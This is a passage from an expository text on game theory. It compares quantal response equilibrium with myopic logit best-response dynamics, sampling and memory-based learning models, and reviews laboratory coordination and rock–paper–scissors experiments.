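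When players revise one at a time, how often each one revises can also matter. In the lopsided matching pennies at λ = 1, the row player wins 85% of the time just after revising but only 27% of the time just after the column player has revised. If each is equally likely to revise, the row player wins 56% of rounds. If the row player revises in 90% of rounds, that rises to 79%. In both cases, the players choose Top 59% of the time and Left 46% of the time. This cannot happen in a potential game, where the stationary distribution doesn't depend on each player's chance of being picked to revise (*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, 2011).

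In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf give another explanation of what is special about potential games. They define a Gibbs equilibrium as a joint distribution in which every player's action is a logit response to the others' current actions. The stationary distribution for Ann and Bob has this property when they revise one at a time, but Blume and Durlauf find that such distributions typically don't exist unless the players are very alike. In the lopsided matching pennies, the stationary distribution exists but is not a Gibbs equilibrium. A row player who has just seen Left chooses Top with probability 0.98. Yet when a random player revises each round, the row player is choosing Top in only 67% of the rounds in which the column player is choosing Left, because the column player has often just moved away from the row player's action.

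### QRE as an approximation to the myopic process

In potential games, the two models turn out to be solutions to the same problem under different restrictions. For any distribution over joint actions, define

F = expected potential + entropy/λ.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm, and it is highest when all joint actions are equally likely. F therefore increases with the potential and decreases as probability concentrates on a few joint actions, though concentration matters less as λ grows.

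Among all joint distributions, F has a single maximum, at the stationary distribution of the myopic process when players revise one at a time. For any other distribution, F is lower by 1/λ times that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are identical.

Now suppose the players must randomise independently. Hold the others' mixed strategies fixed and shift a little of one player's probability from action b to action a. F then changes at the rate

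(expected potential with a − expected potential with b) − (ln p(a) − ln p(b))/λ.

By the definition of a potential, the first bracket equals the difference between the player's expected payoffs from a and b. The rate is zero when p(a)/p(b) = exp(λ × that difference), which is the logit rule applied to expected payoffs. If this holds for every player and every pair of actions, the strategies form a QRE. So the QREs of a potential game are exactly the points where F is stationary among independent strategies.

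In the matching game at λ = 3, F is 1.25 for the one-at-a-time process, 1.04 at each lopsided QRE and 0.96 at the even QRE. The even QRE is a saddle point of F, which rises if both players lean towards the same action and falls if they lean towards opposite ones. Below λ = 2, the even QRE maximises F among independent strategies.

Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. To study a magnet made of many interacting atoms, they replace each atom's fluctuating neighbours with their average, which makes the atoms independent and the problem much easier. QRE does the same to the players in a potential game. This doesn't make QRE a worse theory of behaviour, since people may respond to averages. But if they respond to actions, QRE leaves out the fluctuations in those actions and the dependence between players that results.

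Anderson and colleagues use a version of F to study their noisy adjustment process. They prove that in a potential game the process never lowers F, so behaviour converges to a QRE, and that a QRE is stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of F. If there are several QREs, the starting point determines which one the players reach. They add that if players reacted to one another's current decisions rather than to the distributions, the model would need one equation for the joint distribution instead of a separate equation for each player.

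### Large groups and sparse networks

The uniqueness of the stationary distribution is a limited advantage, because the distribution can average over very different patterns of play. Suppose 100 people revise one at a time with λ = 3, and each earns the fraction of the other 99 that they match. In the symmetric QREs, each person takes the first action with probability 0.50, 0.93 or 0.07. In the myopic process's stationary distribution, each action has an average frequency of one half, but the group is almost never evenly split. A split of 94 to 6 in favour of the first action is about 350,000 times as likely as an even one, and so is the reverse. The group spends very long periods near one lopsided QRE before it moves to the other.

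Blume and Durlauf make the same comparison for large λ and conclude that the even solution has no counterpart in the long-run behaviour of the process. This conclusion does not hold below λ = 2. There, the even solution is the only QRE, and a large myopic group stays close to an even split because there are far more ways to divide 100 people evenly than to have them all agree.

The two models' predictions converge in large groups because the fraction of people taking an action fluctuates less as the group grows, so responding to the current fraction is almost the same as responding to its average. Blume and Durlauf report that when everyone interacts with everyone else, a differential equation based on the mean-field model closely tracks the process over any fixed period if the population is large enough.

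Even in a large population, the two models can differ if people respond to only a few neighbours. Suppose the same people sit in a long ring, and each earns the fraction of their two neighbours that they match. Expected payoffs in a symmetric QRE are the same as before, so at λ = 3 there is again a QRE in which everyone takes the first action with probability 0.93. But if myopic players revise one at a time, each pair of neighbours matches 82% of the time in the long run, which produces alternating runs of the two actions, averaging five or six people each. About half of the ring takes each action at any moment, so no convention covers the whole ring.

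QRE can also describe local differences, but only as fixed differences between people. Blume and Durlauf give an example with five people in a line and a λ of about 5.7 in the units used here. In one QRE, the probabilities of the first action are 0.01, 0.06, 0.50, 0.94 and 0.99 from one end of the line to the other. The boundary between the two conventions always lies at the middle person, whereas in the myopic process it would wander along the line and eventually disappear.

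This makes the myopic model hard to test in the large, anonymous populations for which its defenders intend it. If people there respond to the population as a whole, the model's predictions are close to those of a QRE over any period researchers are likely to observe. The two models differ most clearly in small groups and sparse networks, where players have more reason to notice that someone is responding to their last action.

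## Models between the two, and how much memory players show

A myopic player responds to a single observation of each opponent, while a QRE player responds as if to infinitely many. Most people presumably fall in between, so one could treat the two models as the ends of a scale and ask where people lie on it. The scale can measure how many people a player observes at once or how many past rounds the player remembers.

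### Responding to a sample

Osawa studies the first version, in a large population whose members meet at random to play a game. Each person observes the actions of k randomly drawn people and applies the logit rule to average payoffs against them. With two actions, let x be the share of the population taking the first one, and let P(w) be the logit response of someone who believes that share is w. The probability that a person chooses the first action is then

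L(x) = the sum over j = 0, …, k of C(k, j) × xʲ × (1 − x)ᵏ⁻ʲ × P(j/k),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of k. A sampling logit equilibrium is a population state that reproduces itself, so that x = L(x).

With k = 1 the sum has only two terms, and L(x) = xP(1) + (1 − x)P(0). In Ann and Bob's game at λ = 0.4, the equilibrium condition is x = 0.08x + 0.69(1 − x), which is the equation for the long-run frequency of yielding when both are myopic. As k grows, the condition approaches x = P(x), which defines a symmetric QRE. At λ = 2, where the two models are further apart, the frequency of yielding changes with k as follows:

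| Observations (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of yielding | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The second observation closes more than half of the gap, but the rest closes slowly.

How large the sample size k must be depends on λ. The sampling error in the observed share shrinks like 1/√k, and the logit rule multiplies the resulting payoff error by λ, so k has to be large compared with λ². For payoffs of around 1 and λ = 10, Osawa suggests that a large-sample approximation needs samples in the hundreds. If k grows only in proportion to λ², sampling error stays as important as logit noise, however large k and λ become.

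### Why small samples favour the worse action

Sampling errors don't cancel out. Suppose players get 2 for matching on a new technology, 1 for matching on an old one, and nothing for a mismatch. If 20% of people use the new technology, its expected payoff is 0.4 and the old one's is 0.8. At λ = 4, people who know the true share choose the new technology 17% of the time.

If each person now observes five others, the average sample contains one user of the new technology. Someone who sees one user still chooses the technology with probability 0.17, but this probability rises to 0.69 with two users and falls only to 0.02 with none. Because an extra user raises the probability much more than a missing one lowers it, people choose the new technology 27% of the time, averaged over all possible samples.

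Osawa calls this effect the variance premium. For two actions whose payoffs depend linearly on x, a large sample multiplies an action's logit probability p by roughly

1 + (λ²/2k) × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p) × d² × x(1 − x),

where d is how much the payoff difference between the actions changes as x goes from 0 to 1. In the example d = 3, and with k = 50 the factor is 1.13, which raises 17% to 19%. The premium is positive when p is below one half, so it always favours the action with the lower expected payoff. If the two expected payoffs are equal, it disappears.

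With three or more actions, the premium is larger for actions whose relative payoffs vary more with what the opponent does, so a myopic player can take a risky action 43% of the time when it has the same expected payoff as two safe ones.

Osawa finds a second bias when payoffs are not linear in the population shares. Suppose the cost of a road is twice the square of the share of drivers who use it. If half of them use it, the cost is 0.5. But drivers who estimate the share from five observations and put it into the formula will expect a cost of 0.6 on average, because an overestimate of the share raises the calculated cost more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Osawa notes that this "curvature premium" depends on how drivers are assumed to estimate costs, so drivers who used another method might not show it.

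### How sample size affects the number of equilibria

Osawa proves that with k = 1, every population game has exactly one sampling logit equilibrium at every λ, and that the population approaches it from any starting point. With two actions the reason is easy to see. If people revise at random times, the share taking the first action changes at the rate

L(x) − x = P(0) − [1 + P(0) − P(1)] × x.

The bracket is always positive because P(1) is less than 1. The share therefore rises when it is below P(0) ÷ [1 + P(0) − P(1)] and falls when it is above that value. With more actions the equation is still linear, and its solution is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain in which each person responds to one other person.

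With k = 2, the equilibrium is still unique if there are only two actions. For larger samples, uniqueness depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is at least as good as hunting stag if at least a fifth of the others hunt hare. Osawa's condition for a single equilibrium at every λ is that this threshold be at most 1/k, which holds for samples of up to five. One hare hunter in a sample of five is enough to make hunting hare at least as good, and as λ grows the whole population ends up hunting hare. With six or more observations, one hare hunter isn't enough. At high λ there are three equilibria, and a population that starts by hunting stag can keep doing so.

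The long-run prediction for myopic players is unique because they observe so little. A person who sees more of the population is less likely to be misled by one unusual neighbour, but this also means that a bad convention can last longer. Osawa connects this to Kreindler and Young's earlier model of how innovations spread. In that model, people who see only a few others can adopt a better technology quickly, because samples that happen to include several early adopters raise adoption more than samples without any lower it.

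### Exact best responses to a sample

Sampling can also replace logit noise. In an action-sampling equilibrium, each person observes k actions and makes an exact best response to them, and the resulting choices have the same distribution as the actions in the sampled population. This equilibrium is the limit of the sampling logit equilibrium as λ goes to infinity with k fixed. Osawa credits the idea to Osborne and Rubinstein (2003).

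In Ann and Bob's game, yielding is the best response if fewer than a quarter of the sample yield. With k = 5, this means at most one person out of five, so the equilibrium satisfies

x = (1 − x)⁵ + 5x(1 − x)⁴,

which gives x ≈ 0.38. The Nash value is 0.25. People in this model never make a mistake given what they have seen, yet they are as far from Nash equilibrium as a symmetric QRE with λ ≈ 0.49.

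The model has one parameter, a whole number. Osawa notes that sampling models have often fitted experimental play better than QRE. Sampling is also a natural explanation for why beliefs vary from one occasion to the next, but it can't be the only explanation, because the beliefs of Friedman and Ward's subjects varied even when the subjects received no new information.

### Large populations as large samples

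When payoffs depend on the whole population, the two models converge in large groups because the last joint action is itself a large sample. If each of N people independently takes an action with probability 0.3, the share who take it typically differs from 0.3 by about 14 percentage points for N = 10, 5 points for N = 100 and half a point for N = 10,000.

If people revise at random times, a large myopic population approximately follows the logit dynamic,

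rate of change of x = P(x) − x.

The rest points of the logit dynamics are the logit QREs, and Blume and Durlauf found that this kind of equation tracks the myopic process. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, study its long-run behavior. When λ is low enough, there is one QRE, and the population approaches it from any starting point. When λ is high enough, there is a stable QRE near every strict Nash equilibrium, where every player would lose by switching. A large myopic population can therefore settle near either convention in a coordination game, but it would have only one long-run state if each person saw only one other person.

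Even a large population may never settle. Cianfanelli and Como give a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie g. For g between 0 and 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to use each action a third of the time, and this is also a QRE at every λ. But if slightly too many people play rock, paper becomes more attractive, then scissors, then rock again. It follows from the logit dynamic that these swings grow once λg exceeds 3. With g = 0.5, a large population with λ above 6 therefore keeps cycling around the QRE. An experimenter who looked only at averages could miss the cycling, because each action would still be used about a third of the time.

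### Memory as a sample of past rounds

A player who faces the same opponent repeatedly can also collect a sample over time. Economists usually model this with a discount γ between 0 and 1. After several rounds, Ann's belief that Bob will yield is

(y₁ + γy₂ + γ²y₃ + …) ÷ (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where y₁ is 1 if Bob yielded in the last round and 0 if he insisted, y₂ is the same for the round before, and so on back to the first round. Ann then applies the logit rule to her expected payoffs under this belief.

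At γ = 0, only the last action counts, so the model is myopic logit best response. At γ = 1, every round counts equally, and the model is smooth (or stochastic) fictitious play. If Bob insisted twice and then yielded, Ann believes he will yield with probability 1 at γ = 0, 0.57 at γ = 0.5 and 0.33 at γ = 1. With these beliefs and λ = 0.4, she yields with probability 0.08, 0.26 and 0.43.

The discount corresponds to a sample size. If Bob's choices are independent and he yields with constant probability, then after many rounds Ann's belief has the same variance as one based on (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted rounds. This number is 1 at γ = 0, 3 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.8 and 19 at γ = 0.9. So a player with γ = 0.8, who reduces the weight on past rounds by 20% each round, may still respond much more like a QRE player than a myopic one.

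The analogy is less exact if both players are learning, because each responds to the other's recent actions and the observations are no longer independent. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, point out that with γ below 1, behaviour can get close to equilibrium but always keeps some correlation from round to round. With γ = 1, each new round changes beliefs less than the one before. In the long run, beliefs follow the same equation as the logit dynamic, with x standing for a belief instead of a population share. The long-memory and large-population models therefore have the same rest points, which are QREs, and can fail to reach them in the same way.

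### Estimates of memory

In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman (1997) tested a simple belief-learning model in laboratory games with various payoffs and information conditions. Some players had long memories, as in fictitious play, some had short memories and responded to the last action, and others were in between. Models that assumed everyone learned in the same way fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

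A single position on the scale can misdescribe a population whose members differ. Suppose a population with λ = 2 plays Ann and Bob's game, and half respond to one observation while the other half respond to the true average. Together they would yield 37% of the time, which is between the frequencies for k = 2 and k = 3 in the table above. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike would wrongly conclude that people observe two or three others.

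Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, estimated a broader model, known as EWA. It gives each action an attraction, A, and players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λA). After each round, the model updates a measure of experience, N, and each action's attraction:

N(new) = ρN(old) + 1

A(new) = [φ × N(old) × A(old) + weight × payoff] ÷ N(new)

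The payoff is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the others' last actions. The weight is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. The three parameters have different jobs:

- δ measures how much players care about payoffs they missed. If Ann and Bob both insist, yielding would have paid Ann 2. With δ = 0.5, yielding gets credit for only 1.
- φ measures how well old attractions survive.
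- ρ determines whether attractions behave like averages or totals. If ρ = φ, they are weighted averages. If ρ = 0, they are running totals, so differences between actions build up and choices become more decisive with experience.

Myopic logit best response is the case δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 0, which leaves only the payoffs from the last round. Smooth fictitious play is the case δ = φ = ρ = 1.

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. They estimated δ at around 0.5, φ at around 0.8 to 1, and ρ at anywhere from 0 to φ. The high values of φ mean that players gave substantial weight to earlier rounds, which is evidence against the myopic model. The estimate of δ is evidence against smooth fictitious play and any other model in which people weigh the payoffs they missed as heavily as those they received. However, belief-based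 models predicted better than EWA in some constant-sum games. The 1997 working-paper version also reports that models in which players learn only from their own earnings often fitted the first part of the data better than belief-based models, but predicted the rest worse.

Critics complained about the number of parameters in EWA. Ho, Camerer and Chong responded in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* with a version that has one free parameter. It fixes some of the other parameters and lets the rest change with a player's experience, so the same person can move from one way of learning to another as play settles down. They report that it fitted better than QRE. If memory varies during a game in this way, no single value of γ describes even one player.

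Memory may also depend on the game. In *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013), subjects played as competing firms and had little information at first. The experimenters recorded both what subjects looked up and what they chose. Subjects learned in several ways, but mainly by responding to their competitors' previous actions. This behavior is closer to the myopic model than Camerer and Ho's estimates are.

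### An experiment with an unstable equilibrium

Cason and colleagues designed a game in which a cycle would be visible in average behaviour. It adds a fourth action, which they call Dumb, to rock–paper–scissors. Each cell gives the payoff to the player choosing the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
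| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

This is the unstable version. In the stable version, a win pays 150 instead of 120, and a tie on rock, paper or scissors pays 60 instead of 90. Both versions have the same single Nash equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each of the other actions a sixth of the time.

The two versions also have the same QREs. Suppose players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability m each, and Dumb with probability 1 − 3m. Rock then earns 210m + 20(1 − 3m) in both versions, because 90 + 120 and 60 + 150 are both 210. Dumb earns 270m in both. As λ rises from zero, the QRE frequency of Dumb rises from 25% towards 50%.

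Under the logit dynamic, the swings between rock, paper and scissors that follow a small disturbance always die out in the stable version. In the unstable version, they grow once λ × 30m exceeds 1, at λ ≈ 0.17. Players who learn by fictitious play should then cycle. At very high precision and with long memory, the cycle leaves out Dumb entirely and averages a third each for rock, paper and scissors. Theorists call this average the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

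Raising pay should therefore distinguish the theories. In theory it has the same effect as raising λ, so QRE predicts more play of Dumb in both versions. Learning theory predicts more in the stable version but less in the unstable one, if λ is above 0.17.

The experiment had 144 subjects in 12 sessions. In each session, 12 people played one version for 80 rounds with a random new partner every round. A tornado warning ended one session after 70 rounds. Subjects earned $5 per 100 points in half the sessions and $2 in the other half. After each round, they saw their partner's action and how many of the 12 had chosen each action.

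| Version and pay | Dumb, all rounds | Dumb, estimated long run | λ at which QRE gives the all-rounds figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 26% | 22% | 0.007 |
| Unstable, low | 37% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Stable, high | 38% | 37% | 0.12 |
| Stable, low | 42% | 45% | 0.24 |

The long-run figures come from Cason and colleagues' statistical model of how the frequency of Dumb changed over the rounds. The last column follows from the QRE condition. In the high-pay sessions, λ per point is half as high as in the low-pay sessions for the stable version, and about a fifteenth as high for the unstable one. It would be 2.5 times as high if QRE were right and subjects responded to dollars with the same precision at both pay rates.

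Cason and colleagues conclude that the data reject the QRE prediction. The evidence is strongest in the unstable version, where the effect of pay has a p-value of 0.05. In the stable version the p-value is 0.21, so the unexpected fall there could easily be chance. Each combination of version and pay had only three sessions. Subjects in a session also influenced one another, and the statistical model's random effects for individual subjects may not fully capture this.

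Learning theory correctly predicted that Dumb would be rarest in the unstable version with high pay. Subjects stated their beliefs in every round, and in that condition their beliefs also kept changing. The average change between rounds fell by only 2% from the first half of the experiment to the second, compared with 20% to 27% in the other three conditions. But the frequency of Dumb generally rose over time, even in the unstable version, and never approached zero.

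The estimated precision is another problem for the learning explanation. It was below 0.07 in every version of the learning model that Cason and colleagues fitted, far from the 0.17 needed for a cycle. At such low precision, learning should lead to the QRE in both versions of the game, and higher pay should make Dumb more common. Precision also didn't rise consistently with pay. Cason and colleagues note that in simulations with 12 players and 80 rounds, Dumb was sometimes less common in the unstable version than the theory predicts, even at low precision. That may explain part of the result, but the experiment gives better evidence against QRE's prediction about pay than for the cycle predicted by the learning model.

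The frequency of Dumb also helps test the myopic model. Dumb is never the best response to a single action. It is attractive only to someone who is unsure whether to expect rock, paper or scissors, because its payoff is 90 against all three. Solving the equation for k = 1 shows that players who respond only to their last partner's action would choose Dumb at most about 26% of the time, in either version and at any λ. Subjects in three of the four conditions chose it much more often.

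This result is weak evidence of how far back subjects remembered, because they could see what all 12 people had just done. Someone who responded only to that distribution would have a large sample but a memory of one round. To estimate memory, Cason and colleagues fitted weighted fictitious play to subjects' actions. The discount γ was 0.83 (standard error 0.11) in the unstable version with high pay and at least 0.99 in the other conditions. These estimates suggest long memories, but the model barely describes the data. The probability it gave to the actions subjects took had a geometric mean of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for random choice.

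EWA did better, with an average probability of 0.33 to 0.35. Its estimates were about 0.9 for φ and zero for δ, as if subjects ignored the payoffs from actions they had not chosen. The zero estimate for δ conflicts with both the myopic model and smooth fictitious play. It may partly reflect habit, since a subject who likes one action and keeps choosing it looks much like one who learns only from that action's earnings.

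The stated beliefs also suggest long memory. For 92 of the 144 subjects, the discount that best matched their beliefs was 1, the highest value allowed. Yet in the second half of the experiment, the average subject's belief about each action moved by 8 to 15 percentage points from one round to the next. After 40 rounds, an average of all past rounds can move by at most 2.4 points, so even the subjects with a best-fitting discount of 1 were probably not simply averaging past play.

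## Experiments on coordination games

People look much more myopic in coordination games than in the experiments of Cason and colleagues or Nyarko and Schotter. In the studies that test the myopic rule most directly, more than 90% of choices were best responses to what the others had done in the previous round. But myopic logit best response assumes both that people respond to the last round and that the logit formula describes how often they fail to make a best response. The high share of best responses is weaker evidence of short memory than it seems, and it is little evidence for or against the logit formula.

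### Twenty people on a circle

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed experiments in which groups of 20 students in Zurich chose between red and blue, all at the same time, in each of 150 rounds. Each student had four neighbours on a circular network and earned 1 unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the students also earned a bonus P for choosing blue and the other half for choosing red, and the two types alternated around the circle.

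After each round, students saw what their four neighbours had chosen. The experimenters didn't tell them the shape of the network, the number of rounds, or what the others earned or preferred. Mäs and Helbing (2020), who use the same data in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, explain that this was deliberate, so that students had enough information to make a best response to the last round but too little to imitate successful players or plan ahead.

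Of all choices, 96% were best responses to the previous round. Mäs and Nax found that the rest, which they call deviations, were rarer when they reduced the payoff more. Mäs and Helbing fitted the logit rule and estimated λ at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.02. With this λ, a student deviates 18% of the time if deviating reduces the payoff by 1 unit, 1.1% if by 3 units and less than 0.1% if by 5.

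These rates matter because how much payoff a student loses by deviating depends on what the group is doing. In the first experiment, each student had two neighbours of each type. If everyone chooses their preferred colour, each student matches two neighbours, and a student who switched would match the other two instead but lose the bonus, P. If everyone chooses the same colour, a student who switches loses 4 − P if they dislike the group's colour and 4 + P if they like it.

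With P = 1 and λ = 1.5, three or four of the 20 students should therefore abandon the mixed pattern in any round, whereas a group that agrees on one colour should have a deviation only about once every nine rounds. Two deviations close together can set off a cascade, because nearby students then have three neighbours on the colour they dislike. Those students switch too, and the switching spreads around the circle. With P = 3, a student who breaks the mixed pattern loses 3 instead of 1, and such a cascade stops at once.

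Three groups played each version. With P = 1, all three soon agreed on one colour and kept to it until the end, although half of each group would have preferred the other. With P = 3, all three stayed in the mixed pattern. Without noise, a group that starts in the mixed pattern would stay there in both versions, so the logit noise improves the prediction. (The potential is also higher for the observed outcome in each case, at 50 against 40 with P = 1 and 80 against 70 with P = 3, though the formula for the stationary distribution doesn't apply when everyone revises at once.)

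### Two groups with different preferences

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran a larger test in Hong Kong, with 240 subjects in 12 sessions of 20. Each session lasted 200 rounds. Subjects played with the other 19 people in their session and earned the average payoff. Members of group A preferred to match on action a, and members of group B on action b. In the first of three versions, the 11 members of group A earned 57 for matching someone on a and 43 for matching on b, while the nine members of group B earned 33 for a and 67 for b. The game has three equilibria, in which everyone chooses a, everyone chooses b, or each group chooses its preferred action.

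Unlike the students in Zurich, these subjects knew what both groups earned. After each round, they saw their own payoff and how many people had chosen each action. Information about earlier rounds disappeared from the screen. From round 11 they had ten seconds to choose, and the computer repeated the previous action of anyone who ran out of time.

Overall, 92.4% of choices were best responses to the last round. The sessions did not settle down for good, though. Each moved between the regions around the three equilibria at least five times, and one did so 27 times. The deviations that drove these moves were far from random:

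| Share of choices that were deviations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a best response in the previous round | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| After a deviation in the previous round | 53% | 46% | 56% |
| Group A, when a was the best response | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Group B, when a was the best response | 21% | 18% | 35% |
| Group A, when b was the best response | 16% | 79% | 13% |
| Group B, when b was the best response | 9% | 5% | 1% |

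People deviated mostly when the best response was the action their group liked less, and someone who had just deviated was likely to deviate again. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to show the others they were unhappy with the current outcome. Deviations also became rarer over the 200 rounds, which a fixed λ cannot explain.

The logit rule can explain at least part of the gap between the groups. If everyone chooses a in the first version, a member of group A who switches loses 57 and a member of group B loses only 33, so the rule predicts more deviations in group B. The repeated deviations are much harder to reconcile with the rule. Under myopic logit best response, each choice is a fresh draw given what the others just did, so one deviation shouldn't lead to another. Some subjects may have had a lower λ than others, which would explain part of the pattern, but the surveys suggest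 that at least some deviated on purpose.

### Does the cost of a deviation matter?

Lim and Neary mainly tested the logit rule by regressing deviations from the best response on the payoffs to the best response and the other action, along with the subject's previous choice, their group and the round. Under the rule, deviations should become rarer as the payoff to the best response rises, and more common as the payoff to the other action rises. Over all sessions, deviations did become rarer as the payoff to the best response rose, but the payoff to the other action had no reliable effect. No single session clearly showed both effects. In the session that came closest, the coefficient on the best response's payoff was zero to three decimal places, and the coefficient on the other action's payoff was positive but not statistically significant.

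Lim and Neary tested something different from Mäs and Nax, so the two results need not conflict. The logit curve fitted to the Zurich data relates deviations to the difference between the two payoffs, whereas Lim and Neary looked for a separate effect of each payoff. Separate effects are hard to find in a game with two actions. In the first version, when one more person chooses action a, a group A member's payoff from a rises by 3 points and their payoff from b falls by about 2.3. For a given group and best response, either payoff therefore determines the other exactly. The regression can separate the two effects only by comparing the two groups, or by comparing rounds in which different actions were best.

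Because the two variables move in opposite directions, raising both coefficients together barely changes the regression's predictions, so errors in the two estimates tend to have the same sign. The estimates had the same sign in 11 of the 12 sessions. The lack of a measured effect for the other payoff is therefore weak evidence that people ignored that payoff.

Lim and Neary argue that their design detects payoff effects better because it has 80 payoff levels, compared with only six in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments. A wide range helps measure how deviations vary with the payoff lost by deviating, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of two payoffs that vary together.

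The way the payoffs were presented may also have mattered. Mäs and Nax's subjects saw a table of payoffs for every number of neighbours choosing each colour, so they could read off how much they would lose by deviating. Lim and Neary showed the payoffs for each pair of players, so subjects had to work out the averages themselves, usually within ten seconds. Their subjects also knew that the other group wanted a different outcome, which gave them a reason to protest.

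That could explain why Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations clustered in time. However, the students in Zurich also deviated less when the best response was their preferred colour, as Hwang and Rey-Bellet note in *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017). Nobody has varied the presentation and the information separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

### Deviations when there are five actions

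With only two actions, a player can deviate in only one way. Lim and Neary therefore ran a five-action experiment with two other economists, reported in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018). In each of five sessions, two populations of ten played for 200 rounds, and the computer randomly paired each subject with someone from the other population. Both earned something only if they chose the same action, and each action divided the gains differently. Subjects knew only their own payoffs. They could revise their action in 90% of the rounds in three sessions and in half of the rounds in the other two.

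Best responses again made up more than 90% of choices, and every session settled on one of the five actions. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83%) were to actions that would pay the subject at least as much as the best response if the partner went along. Random choice among the other four actions would have given about 62%, based on the counts Hwang and colleagues report. Once a population has settled, those four actions all pay nothing, so the logit rule makes them equally likely and predicts nearly the same share as random choice. It therefore doesn't account for subjects' tendency to deviate toward actions that could pay them more.

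Hwang and colleagues also found that deviations were rarer when they reduced the player's payoff more, in all five sessions (p < 0.001). They describe Lim and Neary's results as showing payoff dependence too, which suggests that the disagreement with Mäs and Nax is mainly about the exact form of that dependence.

But the effect of cost is too small for the logit formula. The estimates correspond to a λ between 0.003 and 0.006 per token, and subjects earned about 100 tokens a round on average. At λ = 0.006, an action that earns 100 tokens less than the best response is 0.55 times as likely to be chosen. With four such actions, subjects would deviate 69% of the time, but they deviated less than 10% of the time. The regression avoids this problem by giving each person a separate baseline rate of deviation, which the logit rule doesn't allow. So people respond to the cost of a deviation, but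 in this experiment one λ cannot explain both how rarely they deviate and how weakly they respond to cost.

### One round of memory or many?

Once a group has agreed on a colour, each round looks like the one before, so it is easy to make a best response to the last round. Someone who just repeats their own last choice will nearly always make one, and so will someone who responds to the average of the past 50 rounds. A QRE player would too, because with λ = 1.5 and P = 1, the first Zurich game has a QRE in which each player chooses the group's colour more than 99% of the time.

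Longer memory affects a player's choices only after the group has switched actions. Suppose that everyone in the first version of Lim and Neary's game switches from b to a and stays there. With a memory discount of γ = 0.8, a member of group A will still prefer b for two rounds after a myopic player would have switched, and a member of group B for four. After a switch from a to b, the delays are three rounds for group A and one for group B, so the average is 2.5 rounds for both groups. With five such switches in 200 rounds, these players would still make a best response to the last round about 94% of the time. This is slightly more than the 92% that Lim and Neary observed, so we can't conclude from their result that people remembered only one round.

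The two kinds of memory should differ most in the session with 27 moves, which also had unusually many deviations from the myopic rule. Longer memory would produce this pattern, but frequent deviations also cause moves, so they could be the reason this session had so many moves.

The designs encouraged short memory as well. Lim and Neary acknowledge that their time limit and limited feedback arguably pushed subjects towards the myopic rule. Mäs and Helbing chose what information to give their subjects with that rule in mind. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how people behave when they have a record of past play and time to study it.

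Mäs and Helbing's second experiment is a better test because the choices in one round could be a poor guide to those in the next. It had 140 subjects in seven groups, and all four of each subject's neighbours were of the other type. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches their neighbours. Under the myopic rule, everyone's best response is then to switch, but if they all switch, they are mismatched again. With P = 1 and λ = 1.5, simulated groups kept switching back and forth for all 150 rounds.

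The real groups did not behave as the model predicted. All three groups with P = 1 quickly settled on one colour. The four groups with P = 3 also swung back and forth only briefly and agreed on a colour much faster than predicted, though in one of them the agreement later broke down. Mäs and Helbing had expected the swings to be brief, because people who see their neighbours switch every round will stop assuming that those neighbours will repeat their last choice. Across both experiments, 96% of choices were best responses, so the myopic rule can predict nearly every individual choice and still fail to predict what the group does.

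This is evidence against myopic logit best response, but it doesn't show what people were doing instead. They may have anticipated the next switch or had longer memories. Suppose a student with P = 1 gives every past round equal weight and has seen the neighbours choose the disliked colour, then the preferred one, then the disliked one again. In the fourth round, the student would expect to earn only a third of a unit less by breaking the pattern and keeping the preferred colour. At λ = 1.5, such a student would keep it 38% of the time, compared with 1% for a myopic student. That much noise would soon break up the swings.

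### What QRE can say about moves between equilibria

When the groups split in the first version of Lim and Neary's game, 11 people choose a and nine choose b. If three people then deviate in the same direction, the best response changes for one of the groups. Myopic players respond to this, and the session moves to another equilibrium. In a QRE, nobody reacts, so the split usually returns in the next round. QRE can therefore describe how noisy play is around one equilibrium, but it cannot predict when the players will leave for another or how long they will stay. The shift could be described as a move from one QRE to another, but the model doesn't explain why it would happen.

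The repeated moves in Lim and Neary's sessions are thus evidence that people respond to recent behaviour, but not necessarily to the last round alone, because players with longer memories would also move, but more slowly. Lim and Neary say their findings about deviations are at odds with QRE, but their objection is to the logit formula, so it applies equally to the myopic model.

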